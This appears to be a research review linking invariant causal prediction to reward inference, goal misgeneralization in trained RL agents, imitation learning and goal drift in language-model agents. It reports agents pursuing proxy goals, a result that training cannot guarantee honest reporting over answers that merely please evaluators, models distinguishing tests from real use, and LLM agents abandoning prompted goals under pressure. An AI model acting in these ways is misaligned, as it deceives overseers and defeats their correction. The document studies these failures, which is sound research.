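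For a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to rewards that the agent has no chance of encountering. More data from the same environment doesn't remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point for rewards that depend on the state and action, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces.

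### When the observer chooses the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines what an observer could learn by designing the environments. It assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state.

Some ambiguity remains whatever the observer does. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each has no effect on behaviour in any environment. The observer also cannot rule out that every state has the same reward, because an agent with that reward function could behave in any way. Amin and Singh show that an observer with complete control can resolve everything else to any desired precision.

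Their method first runs a knockout tournament to find the best state. The observer pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets the agent either stay in one state or move to the other. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. The observer then lets the agent choose between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. By changing α until the agent is indifferent, the observer learns where that state's reward lies between the worst and the best. With 100 states, about 20 experiments are enough to estimate every reward to within 1% of the range.

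Real observers rarely have so much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. Suppose squares x and y both give rewards, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 walks four steps to y and stays there rather than walking eleven to x. Then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of x. A maze in which the agent always goes to x may give no such lower bound on y. In the simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even with the best of more than a thousand combinations of a single maze and a selection rule, the estimated reward of some square was off by more than 5 on average.

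### Agents that choose partly at random

An optimal agent's choices show only which of two actions is better, but if the agent sometimes takes the worse action, how often it chooses each one also shows how much better the other is. Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise their reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which measures how evenly they spread them over the available actions. A larger λ makes the agent's choices more random.

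Let v(s) be the most such an agent can expect from state s onwards, including the entropy bonus. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where R is the reward and P gives the probability of each next state. The agent chooses a with probability π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ]. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R = λ log π − γPv + v.

An observer who knows λ, γ and P can estimate π by watching the agent, but v remains unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of v produces a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the choice probabilities provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves the n values of v undetermined.

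A second environment has its own π, P and v, but R is the same. Equating the two expressions for R eliminates it:

(v₁ − γ₁P₁v₁) − (v₂ − γ₂P₂v₂) = λ log π₂ − λ log π₁.

The system has one such equation for each state and action, and 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The equations can never determine all the unknowns, because adding a constant to every reward changes v₁ and v₂ without changing behaviour. The rank, or number of independent equations, is therefore at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank equals 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition that was harder to check.

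### Two squares and two actions

With λ = 1, the mouse in the earlier example is indifferent on a dry floor, so it stays and switches equally often. If the floor is icy and each attempt to switch fails half the time, but the mouse still loses or gains the pellets for switching, then trying to leave the right square becomes attractive, because half the time the mouse collects two pellets and can try again. Solving for its behaviour shows that it tries to switch 42% of the time on the left and 58% on the right.

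An observer who knows the floors, λ and γ, but not the rewards, can write four equations. The table gives the coefficient of each unknown, where 1 denotes the dry floor and 2 denotes the ice.

| | v₁(left) | v₁(right) | v₂(left) | v₂(right) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Right, stay | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −0.18 |
| Left, switch | 1 | −1/2 | −3/4 | 1/4 | −0.18 |
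| Right, switch | −1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0.15 |

The first two rows add up to the same equation as the last two, so only three are independent, which is the required rank of 2 × 2 − 1. Let x be the gap between v(right) and v(left) on the dry floor, and y the same gap on ice. Subtracting the first row from the second gives y = x + 2/3, and subtracting it from the third gives x/2 = y/4 + 1/3, so x = 2 and y = 8/3. Putting x back into the formula for R gives the true rewards, up to a constant: 0 for staying left, −1 for switching right, 1 for staying right and 2 for switching left.

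The spare equation also lets the observer check the assumptions. If the mouse had tried to leave the right square 70% of the time on ice and otherwise behaved as before, the rows would have been inconsistent, and no single reward would have explained its behaviour on both floors. The observer would then know that the reward had changed or that some other assumption was wrong. This check plays the same role as ICP's invariance test.

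The method works here because the mouse gives up pellets for attempting a move, even if the move fails. If it gave up or received pellets only on arrival, the reward would be potential shaping on every floor, and the mouse would choose at random however slippery the ice was. Cao and colleagues rule this out by letting the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. Changing the discount factor could still reveal the arrival-based reward. With a factor of 0.9, a mouse that gives up one pellet to go right gets back two, which are worth 1.8 after discounting.

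### Environments that leave the reward ambiguous

The environments must also differ enough. If only 1% of attempts to switch failed on the ice, the rank would still be 3, but the two floors would be almost the same. An error in the estimated choice probabilities would then distort the inferred gap at least fifty times as much as when half the attempts fail. Weak interventions cause a similar problem for ICP.

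Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition in simulations. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible. In a grid of 100 squares, the condition held when the two environments differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray, with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. It also held when only the discount factor differed.

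But no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function fully if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, if an agent carries an umbrella when it rains, its choices can show whether it prefers to have the umbrella in the rain, but not whether it prefers rain to sunshine, because it can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this in general. In one of their examples, a company chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons it doesn't control. The matrix they use to test identifiability had rank 552 in this example, and full identification required a rank of 799.

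An ambiguous reward may still be good enough for predicting behaviour. In a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues found that observing more than four environments did not narrow down the reward any further, but any reward that fitted the four led to optimal behaviour under other wind patterns. They prove that the fitted rewards all lead to optimal behaviour in a new environment exactly when watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. For example, the umbrella carrier's feelings about rain matter for predicting its behaviour only if it can move to a drier town.

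Which environments the observer sees can matter more than how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second, but a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first.

Restricting the form of the reward also makes it easier to infer. For the company, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, and could then identify the weights exactly from two environments. If the reward depends only on the state, even one environment can be enough.

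Such a restriction can also make the observer confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the observer assumes that the mouse's reward depends only on which square it is in. From the mouse's behaviour on the dry floor, the observer would infer that it likes both squares equally, and from its behaviour on the ice, that it prefers the left square by one pellet per step. Each environment alone gives a unique but wrong answer, and the observer can detect the error only because the two answers disagree.

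### How the assumptions compare with ICP's

None of these papers sets out the parallel with ICP, so the comparison in this table is original.

| | ICP | IRL with several environments |
|---|---|---|
| Must stay the same | The target's mechanism | The reward function |
| Assumption about what nobody observes | No hidden confounders | A known planner |
| Must differ | The distributions of the right predictors, often the parents | The dynamics or the discount factor |
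| Result from one environment | No causes reported | Many rewards fit |
| What the user must know about each environment | Its label | Its transition probabilities |

As the first row shows, IRL avoids a problem that ICP has with agents. An agent's decision rule often changes with conditions even when its goal does not, and IRL uses those changes to infer the reward.

The reward must still be the same in every environment, though *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes this by letting the reward vary over time. It uses assumptions about sparsity and rank to limit the possible rewards, because without some limit, a separate reward for each moment could explain almost any behaviour.

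The second row is the most demanding. The planner is the rule the agent uses to turn a reward function and its knowledge into behaviour, and the mathematics above assumes that the observer knows this rule, including the value of λ. Suppose the mouse is twice as random on ice as on the dry floor, with λ equal to 2 instead of 1, and the observer doesn't know. The mouse will then try to switch 46% of the time on the left and 54% on the right. The observer will infer rewards half their true size and won't notice the error, because the spare equation will still balance. A hidden confounder can also bias a regression without being noticed. A researcher can sometimes rule out confounders by randomising the predictors, but the observer would learn nothing about λ by randomising the floor.

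ICP has the advantage in the last two rows because its user needs only the environment labels. In IRL, either the observer and the agent must both know how actions lead to outcomes, or the observer must know the agent's mistaken beliefs about this. Rolland and colleagues allow for estimated transition probabilities, but only if the system is far enough from losing rank that estimation errors can't matter.

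### Is there an error bound?

ICP limits the chance of naming any false cause to α. The results of Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues mostly assume that the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities exactly, so they give little information about errors from limited data. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a sequel to Amin and Singh's paper, bounds the number of mistakes an observer makes when someone else chooses the tasks.

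The closest result to ICP's guarantee is in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026), where the observer chooses from a fixed list of environments. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent's degree of randomness is known. After observing every environment in turn for a while, the method picks whichever one should add the most information. It then calculates a region that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the true weights, so far as the listed environments can reveal them.

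There is also a bound on how much reward an agent would lose by following the inferred reward instead of the true one. In the listed environments, the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment may add a loss that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it may depend on parts of the reward that the listed environments don't reveal.

This guarantee holds only after the observer has gathered enough information about every part of the reward that the environments can reveal, whereas ICP's holds even when the environments are uninformative. When that point comes depends on the unknown reward. In the experiments, the first phase was simply set to a third of the budget.

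The experiments also show the danger of relying on one environment. Villin and colleagues trained on ten random environments of uneven similarity, with 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. A reward inferred from a single environment had a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for copying the agent's behaviour. The loss was also 0.20 when they cycled through the ten environments equally, and 0.14 with their two-phase method. In a separate test with mazes, the method often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent wandered aimlessly in them, which showed that it had no preference among the remaining squares.

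ICP's proof strategy could in principle provide a bound without the warm-up. An observer could test every possible reward against the behaviour in all environments, keep those that pass at level α, and report only what they have in common, such as "switching right is worse than staying left". The true reward would pass with probability at least 1 − α, so the report would be false with probability at most α. If the environments were uninformative, the report would be nearly empty. This argument is an extrapolation from ICP, and it holds only if the assumed planner is correct.

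### When the planner is unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without that assumption, an agent's behaviour does not determine its reward function, even if we observe it in every environment. A planner that always chooses the best action for a reward R behaves identically to one that always chooses the worst action for −R, because the worst action for −R is the best for R. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and is perfectly good at getting it would behave the same in any maze as a mouse that hates cheese and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

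The formula R = λ log π − γPv + v has the same symmetry, since reversing the signs of λ and v reverses the sign of R. For the mouse on two floors, an observer who took λ to be −1 would infer rewards of 0, 1, −1 and −2, and all four equations would still hold. The rank condition fixes the reward only because the observer assumes that the agent is trying to get more of it.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning a planner and reward into their opposites takes only a few extra instructions, so both pairs are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as a planner that ignores the reward and follows the observed behaviour, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. Any full explanation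 must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains little else.

They also conjecture that a sensible account of human biases would be more complex than these useless ones. The formal results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

Someone who wants to help the mouse needs to know which description is correct, because that determines whether to give it cheese or take the cheese away. Either description predicts the mouse's behaviour as long as its planner stays the same, but if the mouse became better at getting what it wants, the two would make opposite predictions. This matters for artificial agents, whose abilities can change with further training.

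Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which say what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are plausible. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Assuming that an agent is usually better than chance at getting what it wants would rule out the perfectly self-defeating mouse. But it would not settle finer questions, such as whether a mouse that goes right less often on ice has become clumsier or cares less about being on the right.

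In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) instead describe the whole set of rewards that fit the data and ask whether the differences between them matter for a given use. If every reward in the set leads to the same optimal behaviour, an observer who wants only that behaviour can pick any of them.

For many kinds of data, an inferred reward function works well within a single environment but can fail completely in a new one. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 10 in one room and −10 in the other has the same average as a reward of 0 in both, so the agent's behaviour can't distinguish them. If the action always leads to the first room in a new environment, the first reward function gives 10 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards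 may depend on the next state, a reward function that fits one environment perfectly can give any average reward for actions whose outcomes have changed.

One suggestion is to combine different kinds of data as well as different environments. If an agent compares short stretches of behaviour and makes random errors of a known kind, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition, leaving not even the ambiguity from potential shaping. The observer must still know how the agent's answers depend on its reward. If the agent reliably reported the option it preferred as the worse one, an observer who assumed its answers were truthful would infer exactly the opposite reward.

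## Experiments: trained agents whose goal and its proxy come apart

Researchers who train an agent know the reward function used in training because they chose it. But the agent may have learned to pursue a proxy, a feature that coincided with the intended goal in training but may not coincide with it later. To find out, the researchers can put the agent in new environments where the goal and the proxy are in different places and watch where it goes.

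In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward, and tested them in environments where the goal and its proxy differed. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the training reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

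In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points, and the level ends when the agent touches the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places after training, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

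Even an agent that can't see coins will sometimes run into one, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the coin more often than this baseline, which suggests that it attracted them a little. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels had a much larger effect, greatly reducing the failures, and moving it more often reduced them further.

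"Run to the right" and "go to the wall" both fit what the agents did. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

The network has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

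### Corners, colours and keys

In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese after training, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Unless the region was quite large, the agents still used the corner as a proxy, even though it no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

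In a third task, the agent learned to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so location could not guide it. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The line had always been yellow in training, so either choice was consistent with what the agent had been rewarded for.

In the last task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

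A wrong goal and a lost skill both lower the reward, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell them apart. They applied the agent-or-device comparison of Orseau and colleagues to simulated paths through a grid, scoring how well each description fit, with lower scores being better. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. A policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. The method put the probability of being goal-directed close to 100% for the first but at only 7% for the second.

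### CoinRun as a problem for ICP

The following example is original. Let Y be the place where the agent stops, W the position of the end wall and C the position of the coin, all measured from the start of the level. Suppose the agent always runs to the end, so that Y = W + noise, where the noise has variance 4. Suppose also that touching the coin doesn't end the level, since otherwise accidental collisions would make the coin a cause of where the agent stops.

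Level length has a mean of 60 and a variance of 100. In environment 1 the coin is at the wall, so C = W. In environment 2 the coin is equally likely to be anywhere between the start and the wall.

| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | mean of Y is 60, variance 104 | mean of Y is 60, variance 104 | Yes |
| {C} | slope 1, residual variance 4 | slope 0.15, residual variance 96.5 | No |
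| {W} | slope 1, residual variance 4 | slope 1, residual variance 4 | Yes |
| {C, W} | best prediction is W, residual variance 4 | best prediction is W, residual variance 4 | Yes |

ICP selects no variables, because the empty set passes the invariance test. Moving the coin didn't change where the agent stopped. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but it doesn't identify what the agent was pursuing.

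If we add a third environment with longer levels, averaging 90, and the coin again in a random place, the mean of Y rises to 90 there, so the empty set fails. {C} still fails, {W} and {C, W} still pass, and ICP reports W. If the coin had stayed at the wall in every environment, C and W would have been equal everywhere. {C} and {W} would both have passed, and ICP would have reported nothing, even with the longer levels.

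ICP gives a different result for an agent that has learned the intended goal, with Y = C + noise. Moving the coin lowers the mean of Y from 60 to 30, so the empty set fails. {W} fails too, because the slope on W drops from 1 to 0.5. Only {C} and {C, W} pass, so ICP returns C using only the first two environments.

Moving the coin can therefore show whether an agent pursues the coin. To find out what else the agent pursues, a researcher also has to move the other possible goals, because ICP identifies no causes when the target's distribution is the same in every environment.

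ICP correctly reports W as a direct cause of where the agent stops, but this doesn't show that the agent was trying to reach the wall, because a solid wall stops any agent that runs to the right. The most informative experiment on these agents uses a wall they can run through, which distinguishes agents that were trying to reach the wall from agents that were only running right. But this changes the mechanism of Y, which violates ICP's assumptions, and {W} would fail if a researcher included the experiment as a fourth environment.

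### How often training must separate the two

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few unusual training levels, like the 2% in CoinRun, are always enough. The paper varied the share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy between one in 100,000 and one in ten, and also included shares of zero and 100%.

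The experiments used three grid worlds modelled on the earlier tasks. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and opens chests. Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mixture. In the corner and key tasks, it produced agents that pursued the proxy until the proxy and the goal differed in about 10% of the levels. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

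Training levels where the goal and proxy differ can fail to correct the agent if they are rare, because they have little effect on its average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the goal and proxy differ in 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with an agent that still pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent can exist, but not that training will produce one, which also depends on what the network learns most easily.

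Their alternative uses regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward in a level falls short of the best possible. Training tries to minimise the largest regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the levels, instead of maximising average reward. An agent that played every level optimally would have zero regret, so an agent whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare the level was in training.

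In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them more often. A more advanced version also edits the stored levels. In the corner task, every version of the method prevented the failure when only 1% of the original levels separated the goal from the proxy. When given the exact best score for each level, the editing version prevented the failure in all three tasks for every share of such levels above zero. It could also prevent the failure when none of the original levels separated the goal from the proxy, if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

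Without the exact scores, the program had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's past attempts. This worked badly on the key task, where an agent rarely scored high by chance in the levels that mattered. On that task, the editing version did worse than ordinary training.

Like ICP, this approach uses varied environments, but its adversary favours levels in which the agent has done badly. Anyone who runs ICP afterwards should collect new runs on the chosen levels, because the old runs influenced which levels were chosen. The approach also needs more than an environment label. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designers can train in levels that separate the goal from the proxy, and that the reward is reliable in those levels.

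### Moving every candidate at once

In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner, past lava that also stayed in one place. Its policy was a decision tree, which is easier for people to read than a neural network. The goal and the lava were both in different places in the test levels, so a failure there doesn't by itself show whether the agent had relied on the goal's position or the lava's.

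In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the objects more systematically. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in random mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal and 96 others learned one goal and then another, training for 3 million steps on each goal. The test mazes contained two objects, drawn from 24 combinations of colour and shape, including some that no agent had seen. For each of the 276 possible pairs, they ran every agent 100 times and recorded which object it reached first.

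Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in the Elo system for ranking chess players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 90% of those remaining pairs, so a simple ranking described most of the agents' choices.

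This comes closer than most experiments to testing whether a goal is invariant, because a single set of scores has to predict choices in environments that weren't used to fit it. But good predictions for pairs of objects in mazes don't show that the same scores would predict choices in another kind of task.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour influenced their maze agent more, but they compared only one pair of objects. Both results concern which features a network learns easily, and neither supports a general rule that agents follow shape or colour.

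Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after learning a second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training made agents value it more, and they learned less about the second goal's new feature than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

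Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their model uses a few numbers to represent how much the agent values different features, and adjusts them in the direction that would raise the training reward. To fit and test it, they trained 190 more agents, adding distractor objects that earned no reward. The model predicted preferences well, including for types of training it had not been fitted to. A researcher could use such predictions to decide which objects to move in the next test.

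### Finding what the reward depends on

The experiments so far test agents after training, but other researchers have tried to build invariance into the learning itself. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) apply ICP directly, with the reward as the target. They measure the reward, so they avoid the problem of an unobserved goal.

They study families of environments that look different but share the same underlying states, dynamics and reward. For example, a robot's camera may move while the physics stays the same. They assume that:

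- each observation reveals the underlying state
- variables affect other variables only at the next time step
- each environment intervenes on a single observed variable

The method first runs ICP to find the causes of the reward. It then runs ICP on each of those causes in turn, and continues until it finds no new variables. An agent needs these indirect causes because it has to plan ahead. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for instance, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires their speeds. Because the method combines the results of many ICP runs, each run needs a stricter error level.

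With three environments and three variables, one of them irrelevant, the method dropped the irrelevant variable. When the researchers intervened on that variable, a linear predictor that used only the other two had no error, while one that used all three could be wrong by any amount. This version of the method tests every subset of variables, so it can't work with images. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a neural version that learns its own features but has no comparable guarantee of finding the causes. After training with two background colours, the neural version predicted the movements of a simulated running animal against new backgrounds better than invariant risk minimization (IRM) did.

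Invariant causal prediction would not necessarily fix the CoinRun agent. The reward depends on the positions of the agent and the coin. The wall limits where the agent can go, so it is an indirect cause of the reward, and the method should keep it. An agent given exactly the variables that matter can still learn to run to the wall if the coin is always there during training.

### Copying an expert in several settings

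Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's actions, so the target is the action. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) uses recordings of an expert in at least two environments. Its method divides each observation into a part that the expert responds to and a part that varies between environments, then trains the agent to act on the first part alone. The method also encourages the agent to stay in situations like those in the recordings.

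They assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the environments do not intervene on the causes of the expert's actions. ICP, however, needs environments that do intervene on those causes. If the data fit these assumptions perfectly, the actions would have the same distribution in every environment and ICP would return no causes, as it did when only the coin moved.

Bica and colleagues' method can still learn a policy because it keeps features that predict the action and removes those that help identify the environment. But it may discourage the agent from using a real cause of the action if that cause varies between environments. Suppose doctors everywhere respond to low blood oxygen, but one hospital has sicker patients. Blood oxygen then helps identify a patient's hospital, so the method may discourage the agent from using it.

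In one experiment, Bica and colleagues tested their method on predicting when doctors would put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. They added a misleading variable that matched the doctors' action 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. Their method predicted the action correctly in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 76.6% to 79.4% for eight alternatives. Four of those used IRM, which generally did not help. The hospital records were real, but the differences between environments were artificial, and the researchers provide no error bound.

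### When the imitator changes its own environment

An imitator can meet new conditions even if nobody changes the task. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a driver, in which the images include a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on when the driver brakes, so it predicts braking very well in the recordings. A network that brakes only when the light is on will do well on those recordings but may never start braking on the road.

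The researchers cite an earlier driving experiment in a video game, in which one network saw the car's recent path and another did not. The network that saw the path predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove only about half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

De Haan and colleagues consider the same 2ⁿ subsets of variables as ICP does. They train a single network to act on any subset by randomly hiding some of its inputs. To find the right subset, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where policies based on different subsets choose different actions, or run the policies and compare their rewards. They estimate how much each variable contributes to success instead of trying every subset.

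In two simple control tasks, the method found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of runs. In three Atari games, it improved on ordinary imitation, and in two of them it did as well as an imitator whose input excluded the misleading variable. Asking the expert did not help in the Atari games. The method did worse when the researchers mixed the input variables, because each input then contained both causes and misleading information.

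Choosing a subset by its reward also assumes that the expert was good at the task. A policy that earns a high reward uses information that is useful for the task, but an expert who was bad at the task would have used different information. The method could then correct the expert's mistakes but misidentify what the expert responded to.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading variable themselves, to simplified environments, and that their method needs access to the environment. The 2020 paper studies the narrower problem of agents that copy the expert's previous action, and its method uses only recordings.

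In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary each run's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert, though it may fail to hide some that don't. ICP, by contrast, may leave out true causes to avoid including false ones.

### What an agent must know in order to adapt

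An agent that does well after many kinds of change must have learned something about how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Richens and Everitt, makes this precise for an agent that is told about each change and chooses the best policy for it. For almost all decision problems of the kind the paper studies, an observer who knows these policies and the agent's utility function can reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility.

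Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain and wins one point if it is right. The agent knows the probability of rain, p, but an observer doesn't. The observer tells the agent that a machine will keep the sky dry with probability q. The chance of rain is now (1 − q)p, and the agent should switch its bet from rain to dry when this falls below one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8.

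The calculation depends on the agent's goal. If a correct bet on rain earned two points instead of one, the agent would switch when the chance of rain fell below a third, and the same observation would imply a p of about 0.53. The observer could find out which goal the agent has by controlling the weather completely. An agent with equal stakes would then switch when the chance of rain was a half, and one that earned double for rain would switch at a third. But this second experiment assumes that the agent always bets as well as it can.

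Richens and Everitt also cover agents that fall slightly short of the best policy. The observer can then reconstruct an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. When the shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. The results exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average, because changing that variable never changes the best decision.

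The proofs apply to problems like the bet on rain, in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. In mazes and CoinRun, each move changes what happens next, so the proofs don't cover them, though Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend the proofs to such cases.

These results are about what an agent knows. They take its goal as a given, fixed utility function, so they can't be used to show that the goal is stable. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun could use it to reach either the coin or the wall.

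### Proxies that training can't separate

Developers can easily move a coin and check whether the agent collected it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where checking is difficult. Developers want an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things the developers can't observe. They reward answers that they judge to be correct. This rewards an honest system, but also one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true.

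Friedl and colleagues prove that if developers use only feedback on a system's behaviour, no training strategy is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The honest and dishonest systems differ only where the developers' judgement would be wrong, and correct feedback never covers those cases. The assumption of a reliable reward, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed in their mazes, fails in those cases. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings, or training that makes honesty likely without guaranteeing it.

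## Measurements on language models: does the goal stay fixed when the setting changes?

When a language model works as an agent, a developer usually writes its goal into the system prompt, the text that the model reads before anything else. The model pursues the goal by using tools such as a search engine or a trading program. Training may also have given the model aims that are not in any prompt.

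Researchers change a language model's setting by adding text to its input, training it further, or moving it between tests and real use. Adding text doesn't change the model's weights, so its action given its complete input is still invariant. Further training changes the weights. A model that can tell a test from real use can infer the environment label. Applying ICP to these experiments is original to this report.

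### Goals written in the prompt

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals called for different stocks. The agent then received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

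The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent puts into the right stocks in a run without pressure, minus the same share in a run with pressure. An agent that puts 90% of the budget into the right stocks without pressure and 50% with pressure scores 0.4. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. They fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal.

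In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. The agents generally did worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with one token repeated for the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

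In ICP terms, the target is the share of new money that goes into low-emission stocks, and the environments are short and long profit-seeking phases. The goal in the prompt alone is not an invariant set, because the same prompt leads to different purchases in the two environments. Adding the agent's record of past trades might make the set invariant. If it did, ICP would report the record but not the prompt's goal, because the goal is the same throughout and so explains none of the change in purchases.

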